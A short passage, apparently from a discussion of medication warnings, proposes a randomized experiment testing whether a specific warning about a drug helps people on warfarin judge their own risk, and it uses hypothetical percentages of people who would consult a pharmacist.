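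None of these experiments compared two such warnings on the same question, so the prediction needs testing. Researchers could randomly assign people to one warning or the other, and ask half of each group to imagine that they take warfarin and half that they are healthy and take no medicine. They would count how many in each group decide to ask a pharmacist before taking the drug in question. If the specific warning raised the share from 30% to 80% among those imagining they take warfarin, but only from 30% to 35% among the rest, it would help people judge their own risk. If it raised both to 80%, it would protect people on warfarin but also send many others to the pharmacist unnecessarily.
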